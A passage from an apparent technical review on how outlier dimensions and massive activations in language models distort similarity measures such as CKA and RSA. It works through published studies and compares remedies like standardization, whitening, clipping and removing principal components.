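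They averaged the token activations in each of 512 texts and computed full CKA maps for 13 language models. Among pairs of layers with a CKA of at least 0.8, non-adjacent pairs outnumbered adjacent ones by a factor of 3.6 to 15.9. They interpret this as evidence that functional similarity extends well beyond neighbouring layers. But a model has many more non-adjacent pairs to begin with. Dividing their counts by the number of available pairs gives a different picture:

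| Model | Adjacent pairs at 0.8 or above | Non-adjacent pairs at 0.8 or above | Reported ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 25 of 25 | 300 of 300 | 12.0 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 35 of 35 | 555 of 595 | 15.9 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 31 of 31 | 376 of 465 | 12.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 27 | 125 of 351 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 32 of 35 | 114 of 595 | 3.6 |

In Gemma-2-2B, every pair of layers passes the threshold, including the first and the last, so the ratio of 12 is just the ratio of available pairs. Either this model's layers hardly change how the texts are arranged, or a few shared components dominate every layer. A similarity map computed without the highest-variance dimensions could distinguish these explanations, but Usama and Jung did not report one.

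The texts are all 128 tokens long, so centring should remove most of the averaged sink. An outlier dimension that varies between texts is more likely to distort the CKA maps.

The sink is a greater concern for the cosine similarity that they use by default to form the groups. This score compares a text's average vector in one layer with its average vector in another, without centring. With the LLaMA2-13B magnitudes from the previous section, the massive activations have a combined length of about 11.6 after averaging, against about 3.8 for the ordinary activations if these are unrelated from token to token. Two layers that shared only the massive activations would therefore have a cosine similarity of 0.90.

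In four of the 13 models, grouping layers by cosine similarity put 46% to 58% of them in a single group. Usama and Jung treat such a lopsided grouping as a failure and switch to CKA. Shared massive activations could have caused the imbalance, but so could real similarity between the layers.

After grouping the layers, the method keeps one per group, discards the others and briefly retrains the model. When it removed half the layers, its models had lower perplexity in 12 of 13 cases than those from ShortGPT, which ranks layers individually. For Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity was 26.7 with this method and 44.9 with ShortGPT, compared with 6.7 for the intact model.

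This success is weak evidence for the maps, because much of it comes from how the method chooses a layer within each group. It keeps the one that changes its input most. When Usama and Jung instead kept the layer most similar to the rest of its group, perplexity for LLaMA-3.1-8B rose from 35 to 450. They also used this second rule to compare ways of grouping the layers of Qwen2.5-7B:

| How the layers were chosen | Perplexity after retraining |
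|---|---|
| Groups from cosine similarity | 35.0 |
| ShortGPT, no groups | 42.5 |
| Groups from CKA | 48.9 |
| Equal blocks of consecutive layers | 99.6 |

The CKA map was clearly better than an arbitrary division into equal blocks, so it contains information about which layers can replace one another. But it was worse than using no map. Each result comes from a single run, and we don't know whether removing outliers would have improved the groups.

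### The missing test

The direct test would be to identify the outlier dimensions of one language model, remove them from every layer and recompute its similarity map. No published study appears to have done this.

*LastOPD* comes closest to answering this question, with a map that compares the layers of Qwen3-1.7B-Base with those of Qwen3-4B. In the original map, CKA averaged 0.98 across the middle layers and varied little between pairs of layers. Removing the most active 1% of dimensions (20 in the smaller model and 25 in the larger) moved the best matches closer to layers at the same relative depth. A few dimensions had therefore hidden some of the differences between layers. Because the map compares two models, we can't tell how much a map of either model on its own would change.

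A model without large outliers would make a useful control. *Model Internal Sleuthing* found that activations in OLMo-1124-7B grow only gradually, with no sudden jump in the middle layers. If a map of this model had the same sharp edges, massive activations would probably not be the cause. As with Llama 3 8B, we would first have to check the tokens at the start of each text.

Other measures suggest that long uniform stretches in CKA maps hide some change. In *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, Wolfram and Schein (2025) examined which texts lie closest to each other in 24 language models and found that these neighbours tend to change from layer to layer. For one news text in Llama-3.1-8B, the ten nearest neighbours at layer 10 were all different from the ten at layer 30. Yet in Usama and Jung's CKA map of the same model, 81% of non-adjacent layer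 pairs score at least 0.8. One study used last-token activations and the other used averages over tokens, so the difference in measure may not explain all of the disagreement.

### When the final layers only looked worse

The clearest reversal of a conclusion about layers concerns word similarity. Earlier studies had found that similarities computed from the final layers of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet match human judgements poorly. A common explanation was that these layers specialize in the model's training task and lose more general information about language. Timkey and van Schijndel suspected that the similarity measure caused the mismatch instead.

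They used four datasets of human ratings for word pairs, with 1,894 words and 4,577 pairs in total. To get one vector per word and layer, they averaged the word's activations over 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences. They then computed the cosine similarity of each pair and correlated these similarities with the human ratings, using Spearman correlation. The procedure resembles RSA, with human ratings in place of a second layer.

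Timkey and van Schijndel repeated the comparison after four different treatments of the vectors:

| Treatment | Effect on agreement with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Subtract each dimension's mean | Large gains in most models, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet |
| Standardize each dimension | The best treatment overall, with gains everywhere except BERT's early layers |
| Subtract the mean and remove the top seven principal components | Generally effective, but the final layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2 still agreed poorly |
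| Replace the values in each vector with their ranks | Gains in every layer of every model, though often smaller than with standardization or component removal |

After treatment, similarities from the later layers matched human judgments at least as well as those from the middle layers. The later layers already contained the information about word meaning, but a few dimensions had masked it in the cosine similarities.

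The treatments' different results help show how outlier dimensions distort similarity. Where subtracting the mean was enough, the outlier dimensions had mainly been pushing all the vectors in the same direction. It was not enough in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, because the outlier dimensions there also have high variance. Standardization reduces that variance to the level of the other dimensions. How well removing principal components works depends on how many are removed. Removing one from RoBERTa worked better than removing seven, and no number significantly improved the final layer of GPT-2.

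The result also casts doubt on some conclusions from RSA. Timkey and van Schijndel point to a 2020 study by Davis and van Schijndel, which used RSA with Pearson correlation. It found that GPT-2's middle layers reflect human-like assumptions about who caused an event, while its final layers obscure them. Outlier dimensions are now a plausible alternative explanation for this pattern, though nobody has shown that the pattern disappears after standardization.

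Timkey and van Schijndel also tested whether the dimensions that dominated the cosine mattered to the models, by setting them to zero one at a time and measuring how much the predicted word probabilities changed. The probabilities hardly changed in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. But Kovaleva and colleagues found that disabling two outlier dimensions in RoBERTa led to implausible predictions, while disabling two random dimensions made almost no difference. An outlier dimension can therefore be essential to a model and still hide what the other dimensions represent.

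We can't apply the reversal directly to CKA maps, because CKA already centres every dimension, which is the first of the four treatments. Centring brought large gains for most of these models. A CKA map is most likely to mislead in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where centring did not bring large gains.

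## What do outlier dimensions do to comparisons between models?

Within one network, the residual connection can carry the same outlier through many layers. Two separately trained models have no such connection, so their outliers raise the similarity score only if both respond to the same feature of the input, such as a token's position or whether it is punctuation. The score falls if only one model has an outlier, or if their outliers respond to different inputs.

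### When outliers match and when they don't

The 768-dimension example covers all of these cases. Suppose two language models process the same tokens, and each has one outlier dimension with variance 1000. Each outlier takes one value on the tokens it marks and another on all the rest. Full stops make up 5% of the tokens, and other punctuation makes up another 5%.

| Model A's outlier marks | Model B's outlier marks | CKA if the other dimensions are unrelated | CKA if the other dimensions are identical |
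|---|---|---|---|
| All punctuation | All punctuation | 0.999 | 1 |
| Full stops | All punctuation | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Full stops | Other punctuation | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| All punctuation | (no outlier) | 0 | 0.03 |

In the second row, CKA is 0.47 whether the other 767 dimensions agree perfectly or not at all, because the score depends only on how much the two sets of marked tokens overlap.

Language models trained on similar text may develop matching outliers. Puccetti and colleagues linked outliers to token frequency, which is much the same in any large collection of English, and massive activations tend to fall on the first token and on early full stops. Outliers are therefore more likely to inflate than to lower the measured similarity when two language models are compared token by token. They can lower it for image networks, because the inputs that dominate a network's activations can differ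 from one seed to the next. Brain recordings have no transformer outliers, so a model's outlier should usually lower its RSA score with a brain, unless the brain responds to the same feature.

The inflated cases follow from the formula for CKA. The studies below do not isolate an outlier that marks punctuation or position, so they do not show how large the inflation is in practice.

### Noise that hides a shared representation

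A model can contain a perfect copy of another model's representation and still get a low CKA score. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* derives how low the score can be. Let X be a representation of n inputs that occupies k directions. Let Y contain the same k directions, rotated, plus d dimensions of independent noise with standard deviation σ.

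The noise adds σ²ZZᵀ to Y's Gram matrix, where Z is an n-by-d table of standard normal values. If d is much larger than n, the inputs' noise vectors all have nearly the same length and are nearly perpendicular to one another. ZZᵀ is then close to d times the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. As σ grows, this term swamps the shared part of Y, and CKA approaches the cosine between X's Gram matrix and the identity:

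CKA(X, Y) ≈ Σᵢλᵢ / ( √n · √Σᵢλᵢ² ) = √(P/n) ≤ √(k/n)

P is the participation ratio of X, which cannot exceed k. With ten equally strong directions and 1,000 inputs, CKA falls to 0.1.

The noise in this derivation fills many dimensions, but an outlier is a single dimension, so we can repeat the calculation with all the noise in one dimension. Y's Gram matrix then has one dominant component that is unrelated to X, and CKA falls to about √P/n on average, or 0.003 in the same example. Noise with the same total variance also lowers CKA more when it is concentrated in one dimension. With unlimited inputs, if X has ten dimensions of variance 1, adding 100 noise dimensions of variance 1 lowers CKA to 0.30, while adding a single noise dimension of variance 100 lowers it to 0.03.

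Linear regression can reveal the copy of X hidden in Y if we predict X from Y, which works perfectly. Predicting Y from X explains only k/n of the variance, because X contains nothing about the noise. The paper therefore based its training penalty on predicting X from Y, so that adding noise would not reduce the penalty. The same check could help to explain a low CKA score between two language models, provided we test the regression on new inputs, because a regression with more dimensions than inputs can fit anything.

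### Twenty-five small language models

High agreement between seeds can come from very few directions. In *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, Parra (2026) trained 25 models with the GPT-2 small architecture, five on each of five kinds of text: simple English stories (the TinyStories dataset), Python files, C functions, and the same C functions compiled into assembly language and into machine code written as hexadecimal text. Parra wanted to know whether training on code makes a model's activations resemble the brain activity of people reading English.

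The main test used Pereira-243, a set of brain scans from six people reading 243 sentences. Each row of a model's activation matrix held the activations at the last token of one sentence, with the earlier sentences on the same topic as context. The rows therefore excluded the first token of the text. For RSA, Parra used correlation distance and Spearman correlation.

| Training text | CKA between seeds, blocks 4–11 | Highest participation ratio | Peak RSA with the brain |
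|---|---|---|---|
| English stories | 0.90 | 26.0 | 0.139 |
| Machine code | 0.86 | 3.3 | 0.057 |
| C | 0.81 | 30.0 | 0.070 |
| Python | 0.71 | 40.9 | 0.064 |
| Assembly | 0.69 | 19.2 | 0.065 |
| None (random weights) | 0.67 | 83.2 | 0.072 |

The machine-code models agreed with one another almost as well as the English models did, but they had only about three effective dimensions and the lowest RSA. When Parra used regression to predict the brain responses from the activations, the average correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.060 for machine code, 0.064 for random weights and 0.122 for English. Parra concludes that agreement between seeds is not enough to identify a brain-like representation.

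With a participation ratio of 3, the largest component must hold between 33% and 58% of the variance. A seed CKA of 0.86 therefore mostly reflects a handful of directions that the five models share. Parra did not identify these directions or check whether any lies along a single dimension. The machine-code text contained only 1% of the distinct words in the test sentences, so the shared directions probably encode some simple property of the text, possibly how much text came before each sentence.

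CKA between the Python and machine-code models was only 0.23, but the Python models could still represent everything that the machine-code models do. For example, if the machine-code models spread their variance evenly over three directions, and the Python models spread theirs evenly over 40 directions that include those three, CKA would be √(3/40), or about 0.27.

Shared dominant directions may also have masked differences between the models in the first block, where the trained models had average participation ratios between 1.7 and 3.6. In that block, the English models were only 0.055 more similar to one another than to the code models, compared with 0.394 in block 4. But early layers often do similar work in different models, so the small gap in the first block could reflect a real similarity.

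### Does the English advantage survive?

Parra tested whether a few dominant directions produced the RSA results by removing the leading principal components from each model's activations. The removal required centring every dimension first, which itself changes correlation distance. The scores below are averages over seeds of each model's best block:

| Components removed | English stories | Machine code | Assembly | C | Python | Random weights |
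|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (centred only) | 0.075 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.047 | 0.049 | 0.042 |
| One | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.028 | 0.039 | 0.025 |
| Two | 0.057 | 0.022 | 0.027 | 0.030 | 0.033 | 0.024 |
| Three | 0.042 | 0.024 | 0.023 | 0.029 | 0.030 | 0.026 |

The English models stay ahead of random weights in every row, so the leading components cannot account for the whole advantage. The lead is 0.033 after centring, 0.036 after removing one component and 0.033 after removing two, but only 0.016 after removing three. Parra reports no significance tests for these differences.

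Centring had a larger effect than any of the removals. It lowered the English models' score from 0.139 to 0.075 and their lead over random weights from 0.067 to 0.033. About half of the original lead therefore depended on the average activation vector, which contains no information about how the sentences differ. Dimensions with large means could have this effect on correlation distance, although Parra did not look for them.

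Parra removed components before computing RSA but not before computing CKA, so we don't know whether the CKA between the machine-code models would still be 0.86 without their leading directions.

On two other sets of recordings, the machine-code models had the highest RSA. With a different set of 384 sentences, they scored 0.096 against 0.090 for the English models. With electrode recordings from patients reading sentences word by word, they scored 0.29, against 0.20 for the English models and 0.13 for models with random weights. Word position could explain the electrode result, if both the brain activity and the models' few dominant directions change steadily over the course of a sentence. Comparing only words at the same position would test this.

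### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The best-known claim about similarity between models comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024). The paper proposes that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some networks learn from images and others from text.

For their main evidence, Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision models and the images' captions to language models. They compared every layer of each vision model with every layer of each language model and kept the highest score for each pair of models. Language models that predicted text better were more similar to the vision models. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that performed well on more tasks were more similar to one another.

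These results use a mutual nearest-neighbour score, the average overlap between each input's ten nearest neighbours in the two models. Huh and colleagues first tried CKA and found only a "very weak trend", even between models of the same kind. They argue that CKA is too strict because it also compares exactly how similar unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates. The trend became clearer as they restricted CKA to smaller neighbourhoods.

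Outliers could have contributed to the weak CKA trend, but Huh and colleagues knew that transformers develop them and clipped the largest 5% of activation values before measuring similarity across image and text models.

### Calibration against shuffled inputs

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue that model size inflates many similarity scores. Larger models usually have more dimensions per layer, which increases the upward bias of ordinary CKA. They also tend to have more layers, so when researchers report only the highest score among all layer pairs, deeper models have more chances to get a high score by luck.

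Width also inflates CKA between models that share some structure. Gröger and colleagues give an example in which the true CKA is below 1, but the score computed from a fixed number of inputs approaches 1 as the layers become wider. Width affects the mutual nearest-neighbour score much less. For unrelated models, its expected value is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours and n is the number of inputs, so with ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs it is about 0.01 at any width.

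To correct both problems, they shuffle the rows of one model's activation matrix, so that each image is paired with a random caption, and recompute the score. Repeating this several hundred times shows which scores can arise by chance. They set a threshold τ at the 95th percentile and rescale the original score s:

calibrated score = max( (s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 )

If the original score is 0.60 and the threshold is 0.45, the calibrated score is 0.27. When the reported score is the highest among many layer pairs, the same shuffle is applied to every layer and the highest score is recorded each time, so the threshold also accounts for the search over pairs.

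Gröger and colleagues applied this method to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same kind of image–caption data as Huh and colleagues. They then measured how strongly similarity to vision models correlated with the capability of the language models:

| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
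| Mutual nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

They conclude that convergence largely disappears for measures that compare all the inputs at once, while models still converge on which inputs are neighbours. A correlation of 0.45 is above zero, but calibrated CKA did not increase systematically with model size. They found the same contrast when comparing video models with language models.

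The original CKA correlation of 0.86 is compatible with the "very weak trend" that Huh and colleagues found. A correlation measures how consistently a score rises, not by how much, so a small increase can still produce a high correlation.

### Calibration does not remove outliers

Shuffling the rows changes which inputs correspond but leaves the variance of every dimension the same. In the 768-dimension example with 1,000 inputs, two models that share only an outlier have a CKA of 0.999. After shuffling, the outliers no longer match, so the threshold is only about 0.006 and the calibrated score is still 0.999. This score correctly shows that the models share something, but not that they share only one dimension.

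Calibration can't correct a deflated score either. If the two models are identical except that the outlier dimension has variance 1000 in one and 1 in the other, CKA is about 0.08 with 1,000 inputs, and calibration lowers it to about 0.05.

Outliers do affect the size of the correction. For normal activations, two unrelated layers with participation ratios P and Q have an expected CKA of about

1 / √( (1 + n/P)(1 + n/Q) )

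With 1,024 inputs and 768 dimensions of equal variance in each layer, the bias is 0.43. If an outlier with variance 1,000 lowers both participation ratios to 3.1, the bias is 0.003. The bias that Gröger and colleagues describe therefore depends on how many directions carry the variance, as well as the layer's width. Clipping outliers usually spreads the variance over more directions, which can increase the bias and make calibration more important.

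### Coarse agreement and exact distances

Later papers dispute what the surviving neighbourhood agreement means. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that a sample of 1,024 is too small to test detailed agreement. Ten neighbours make up about 1% of such a sample, so two inputs can be neighbours just because the sample contains nothing closer. A vision model and a language model might both match one car with another, but if the sample had more cars, the closest match might be a car in the same pose for the vision model and one of the same make for the language model.

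With the same 1,024 image–caption pairs as queries, increasing the number of candidate neighbours to 15 million lowered the ten-neighbour score between one vision model and one language model from 0.135 to 0.008. The score remained stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the number of candidates. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept much higher scores as the candidates increased, so the drop isn't an automatic result of using more data. With a million candidates, the link between language-model capability and the ten-neighbour score also disappeared.

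Koepke and colleagues also examined which principal components produce the agreement between models. They compared the vision model DINOv2-base with the language model OpenLLaMA-3B on 5,000 images with detailed captions. In each model, the top three components held about 30% of the variance but accounted for 80% of the weight in CKA. RSA between the models fell from 0.75 with only those components to 0.55 with all components, while CKA changed by 0.01. Adding each lower-variance component brought a model's distances closer to those computed from its full activations, so these components were not just noise. Vision and language models seem to share a broad arrangement of the inputs but differ in the details, and CKA mostly measures the broad arrangement.

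*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects to a different part of the argument. CKA differs from a nearest-neighbour score in two ways. It compares all inputs instead of only close neighbours, and it compares numerical similarities instead of only which inputs are linked. To separate these differences, the paper builds a minimum spanning tree for each model, which is the set of links that connects every input with the smallest total distance, and counts the links that two models' trees share.

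After calibration, overlap between the trees increased with model capability, much like the nearest-neighbour score. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across 204 pairs of models. You et al. infer that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods, but the result supports this only weakly, because most links in such a tree join inputs that are close together. They also used only 1,024 pairs, so their result doesn't resolve the objection about sample size.

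Next, they gave a shared link less weight if the two models disagreed about its length. At a moderate setting, where a 10% difference in length reduces a link's weight to about 0.39, the nearest-neighbour score kept 39% of its original value and the tree score kept 35%. A stricter test is bound to lower the scores, but the scores also rose less with model capability. Models therefore converge more clearly on which inputs belong together than on how far apart they are.

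### How much of the dispute could outliers explain?

To explain their results, Gröger and colleagues point to the width and depth of the models, Koepke and colleagues to the number of inputs, and You and colleagues to whether a measure requires distances to agree. These explanations mostly don't involve outliers. You and colleagues clipped large activations before computing every score, and Koepke and colleagues did so for CKA and nearest neighbours. Gröger and colleagues followed the original study's protocol, so clipping probably limited outliers in their experiments too.

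Outliers are also an unlikely cause of the original upward trend. An outlier that marks punctuation or caption length in a language model usually has no counterpart in a vision model, so it should lower CKA between them. Outliers could therefore produce a rising trend only if they were weaker in the more capable language models. Choosing the best-scoring pair of layers also somewhat reduces their effect, because it tends to exclude layers in which an outlier lowers the score.

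The RSA results of Koepke and colleagues are more vulnerable to outliers. They did not clip activations before RSA because they reasoned that RSA uses ranks. But outliers affect the distances before RSA ranks them. RSA scores between vision and language models were only 51 to 58% of those between two vision models, compared with 83 to 92% for CKA. Outliers in the language models could have lowered the RSA percentages.

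Outlier dimensions probably do not explain the whole gap. If an unmatched outlier had dominated the distances in OpenLLaMA-3B, it would have been among the top components, and agreement with the vision model should have been poor when only those were kept. Instead, agreement was highest with only the top three components. Repeating the RSA comparison with clipped activations would show how much of the gap remains.

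## Does standardizing, removing or clipping dimensions repair the scores?

Standardizing, clipping or removing dimensions can repair a score when each high-variance direction lies along a single dimension, as it often does in transformers. These treatments do little when the dominant direction is spread across many dimensions. Removing principal components works in both cases, but it can delete structure that the two layers share.

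### Standardization

Standardization replaces each value with its distance from the dimension's mean, measured in standard deviations:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Standardizing gives every dimension a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. It was the best treatment overall in Timkey and van Schijndel's word-similarity tests, and it also corrects both errors in our 768-dimension example.

When the two layers share only an outlier of variance 1000, standardizing lowers the numerator of CKA from 1,000,000 to 1 and the denominator from 1,000,767 to 768, so the score falls from 0.999 to about 0.001. When the layers differ only in the outlier's scale, standardizing makes them identical, so the score rises from 0.06 to 1.

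These are population values. With 1,000 inputs, chance correlations would leave the first score at about 0.43, because standardizing gives each of the 767 unrelated dimensions as much weight as the outlier. Standardized scores therefore need a correction for sample size more than raw scores do.

In BERT and RoBERTa, each layer ends with a normalization that multiplies every dimension by a learned weight γ and adds a learned bias β. Both are unusually large in the outlier dimensions. Standardizing the layer's output cancels both exactly, apart from the sign of γ, which doesn't affect CKA. GPT-2's layers don't end with this normalization, so this justification for standardizing doesn't apply to them.

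The repair works only if the outlier lies along a single dimension. Suppose we rotate each layer so that the direction with variance 1000 is spread equally across all 768 dimensions. Each dimension then has a variance of about 2.3. Standardizing divides them all by the same number, which doesn't affect CKA, so the score stays at 0.999.

The table covers cases between these extremes. In every row, the two layers share only the dominant direction and have a raw CKA of 0.999.

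| Dimensions the direction runs across | Variance of each | CKA after standardizing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1000 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 101 | 0.11 |
| 28 | 37 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 11 | 0.93 |
| 768 | 2.3 | 0.999 |

Standardization stops working at around 28 dimensions, the square root of 768. To see which row a real layer resembles, we can square the weights of its first principal component. The squares add up to 1, so if the largest is near 1, the component lies almost entirely along a single dimension.

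### What standardization costs

Standardizing can create the kind of falsely low score it is meant to remove, because standardized CKA, unlike raw CKA, does not give a perfect score to two layers that differ only by a rotation. In one example, a layer has its outlier along a single dimension, and the other layer is a rotated copy in which that direction is spread across all 768. Their CKA is 1 before standardizing and 0.06 afterwards, because standardizing makes the first layer's variances equal but leaves the second layer's as they were.

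No version can avoid this drawback, because a measure unaffected by both rotations and the rescaling of single dimensions would have the same problems as whitening, which are described below.

Rotation can greatly change a coordinate-dependent measurement. Raju splits a layer's dimensions into random halves, computes a dissimilarity matrix from each half and correlates the two matrices. Rotating one representation onto its own principal components reduced this correlation from 0.903 to nearly zero, while CKA between the original and rotated versions stayed at 1.

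The loss of rotation invariance matters less when we compare layers of the same transformer, because the residual connection carries the same coordinates from layer to layer. Two separately trained models don't share coordinates, so one may represent along a single dimension what the other spreads across many.

Standardization also gives dimensions that hardly vary the same weight as the others. Suppose two layers share 100 dimensions of variance 1, and their other 668 dimensions contain unrelated noise with variance 0.01. Raw CKA is 0.999, while standardized CKA is 0.13. If the low-variance dimensions are noise, the raw score is the better summary. But variance alone doesn't show whether a dimension is noise, since Salfati's perplexity results suggest that GPT-2's predictions depend on many of its low-variance directions.

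Standardizing also leaves RSA sensitive to an extreme value on a single token. If one token out of 1,000 has a massive activation, standardizing reduces the dimension's variance to 1, but that token is still about 32 standard deviations from the others. If the other 767 dimensions were normally distributed, this dimension would still supply about a quarter of the variance in squared Euclidean distances. Two layers that shared only this dimension would have a Pearson RSA score of about 0.25, compared with a CKA of 0.001.

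We should compute the means and standard deviations from the inputs we are comparing. For example, if we divided dimension 788 of Llama-3.1 by its standard deviation at tokens inside the text, we would also shrink it at the token just before the model's decision, where it did not distort the scores.

### Whitening

Whitening gives every principal component the same variance. It replaces the centred layer X with

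X(XᵀX)^(−1/2)

which removes the correlations between dimensions as well as the differences in scale. A dominant direction loses its extra weight whether it lies along one dimension or runs across all of them. With unlimited inputs, two layers that share only that direction score 0.001 in both cases. CKA also remains unchanged by rotation. For two layers of the same width, CKA after whitening is the mean-squared form of CCA.

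However, whitening discards all information about variance. Kornblith and colleagues proved that a measure with this property can't distinguish between layers that have at least as many dimensions as inputs. For example, when the two numbers are equal and layers X and Y both have linearly independent rows, the invertible matrix A = X⁻¹Y turns X into Y. A measure that ignores invertible transformations must therefore give X and Y the same score against any third layer, whatever they represent.

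Any two whitened layers of that kind therefore have a CKA of exactly 1. Scores are still inflated when there are only slightly more inputs than dimensions. With 768 dimensions, two unrelated layers would average about 0.77 after whitening on 1,000 inputs and 0.08 on 10,000. Layers with 4,096 dimensions would need about 41,000 inputs to bring the average down to 0.1.

### Removing dimensions

If a few dimensions distort CKA, we can delete them and compute CKA on the rest. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) does this to measure how perturbations change a language model's activations. It ranks the dimensions by their variance in the clean activations, then removes the top five from both the clean and perturbed activations.

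Removing the same dimensions from the original and perturbed representations keeps the comparison fair, because ranking each separately could remove different dimensions. A new outlier created by the perturbation would also still affect the score, which is reasonable in a study of perturbations, where such an outlier is one of the effects of interest. Two separately trained models need separate lists of dimensions to remove, since their dimensions don't correspond.

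The paper cites Davari and colleagues to justify removing outlier dimensions. But their theorem is about groups of inputs that move away from the rest, and removing five dimensions would not help if those inputs had moved along hundreds.

Removing too few dimensions is usually worse than removing too many. If our example had a second outlier with variance 300, removing only the first would leave a CKA of 0.99 between layers that share nothing else. Removing five dimensions when there is only one outlier discards four of the 767 ordinary dimensions. Plotting the score against the number of dimensions removed would show where the score stops changing much. We should choose which dimensions to remove by their variance in each layer, preferably measured on separate inputs. If we chose them by how much their removal changed the score, we could push the score towards the result we wanted.

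### Removing principal components

Removing the first principal component works even when the dominant direction is spread across all 768 dimensions. In that example, it lowers the score from 0.999 to 0. But layers with no outliers also have a first component, and removing it may discard what the two layers have in common.

In Koepke and colleagues' comparison, the vision and language models matched most closely on their top three components, so removing those components would have hidden the broad arrangement of inputs that the models share.

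A fixed rule for how many components to remove is therefore risky. Mu and Viswanath, who developed the all-but-the-top method that Timkey and van Schijndel tested, suggest removing one component for every 100 dimensions, or seven for a 768-dimension layer and about 40 for a 4,096-dimension layer. If a layer's singular values fell off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, as in Raju's synthetic data, removing seven components would discard about 92% of the variance, even if the layer had no outlier dimension.

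Reporting the score after each removal, as Parra did, is more informative than reporting a single corrected score, because readers can see how much the conclusion depends on the number of dimensions removed.

### Clipping at the 95th percentile

Clipping limits extreme values without deleting a dimension. It has become common in research on whether models converge, but papers describe the procedure differently. Huh and colleagues normalize each activation vector to length 1 and truncate elements "above the 95-th percentile". Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, clip at the 95th percentile of absolute values, then normalize. Koepke and colleagues normalize, then clip at the 95th percentile of "the norm of the activations".

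Read literally, the first description limits only large positive values, which would leave the massive activation of about −1,277 in LLaMA2-13B unchanged. The third would do nothing if "norm" meant the length of a vector, because normalization gives every vector length 1 and no single value can exceed that. Both papers probably mean absolute values, as Wang and colleagues state. The descriptions also do not specify whether the percentile covers the whole layer or is computed separately for each vector or dimension.

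Suppose we clip values at the 95th percentile of absolute values over the whole layer. In the 768-dimension example, this limit is about 1.96, and clipping reduces the outlier's variance from 1000 to 3.7. The score for layers that share only the outlier falls from 0.999 to 0.02, and the score for layers that differ only in the outlier's scale rises from 0.06 to 0.99. Clipping repairs both scores almost as well as standardization, and we don't have to identify the outlier first.

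Separate limits for each dimension would not have this effect, because each limit would rise with its dimension's variance. About 5% of the outlier's values would be clipped, as in every other dimension, and the outlier would still dominate.

Clipping the whole layer can also erase a dimension. If the outlier dimension has a mean of 180 and a standard deviation of 32, essentially all of its values exceed the limit and become the same number. Subtracting each dimension's mean before clipping would prevent this.

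Clipping before normalization also prevents an outlier from shrinking an input's other values. If two inputs have values of 60 and 5 on the outlier dimension and typical values on the other 767, their vectors have lengths of about 66 and 28. Normalizing first makes the first input's typical values less than half as large as the second's, and clipping the outlier afterwards doesn't restore them.

*Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) checks whether outliers distort the participation ratio by clipping only the five highest-variance dimensions, at three standard deviations from the mean. This hardly affects a normally distributed outlier dimension, whose variance would fall from 1000 to 995. It has more effect on a massive activation, but the extreme value inflates the standard deviation that sets the limit. If one token out of 1,000 had a value of 17,664, as in Qwen3-8B,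 clipping would reduce the dimension's variance from about 312,000 to 2,800, which could still dominate the other dimensions.

The same paper found that the largest dimension held about 9% of the variance on average, ranging from 1% to 17% across models, and described this concentration as moderate. The concentration may be greater in CKA, which squares the variances. After squaring, a dimension with 9% of the variance outweighs all the others combined if their participation ratio is above about 100. For a dimension with 17%, the ratio only has to be above about 24.

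The table below compares three treatments on layers that share only the source of the dominant component. The layers are the 768-dimension and 128-token examples from earlier sections. Clipping uses one limit for the whole layer. Raw CKA is 0.999 in each case, and the other figures are approximate.

| Source of the dominant component | Standardize | Clip | Remove first component |
|---|---|---|---|
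| One dimension, all inputs | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Two dimensions, one input | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 |
| All dimensions, one input | 0.999 | 0.01 | 0 |
| All dimensions, all inputs | 0.999 | above 0.99 | 0 |

### Dropping sink tokens

Dropping sink tokens is usually the better remedy for massive activations, provided we drop the same rows from both layers. It may also weaken some outlier dimensions. Timkey and van Schijndel found that the outlier dimensions of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet respond especially strongly to full stops, to the first position in the text, or to both. If a dimension had one value on full stops and another on everything else, dropping the full stops would make it constant, and centring would remove it. If it also varied widely among the remaining tokens, we would still need to standardize or remove it. Either way, the new score would not measure how the models represent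 full stops.

### Removing what the task does not need

The treatments described so far use only the activations. A 2026 proposal also uses the network's weights to separate the features that the network's function requires from those it does not.

The idea builds on *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, in which Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) studied networks with one hidden layer and a broad class of weight changes that leave the output the same. They proved that these changes affect the hidden activations only by adding, duplicating or rescaling features. In one demonstration, they added a unit with zero output weight to a small network, duplicated it and rescaled both copies. The network still computed the same function, but its table of similarities moved towards that of a network that solved the same task with a different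 function.

*Contravariance Theory* shows that duplication alone can ruin a CKA score. Suppose one network has M copies of feature 1 and one copy of feature 2, while another has one copy of feature 1 and M of feature 2. Dividing the output weights among the copies keeps the two functions identical. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, then

CKA = 2M / (M² + 1)

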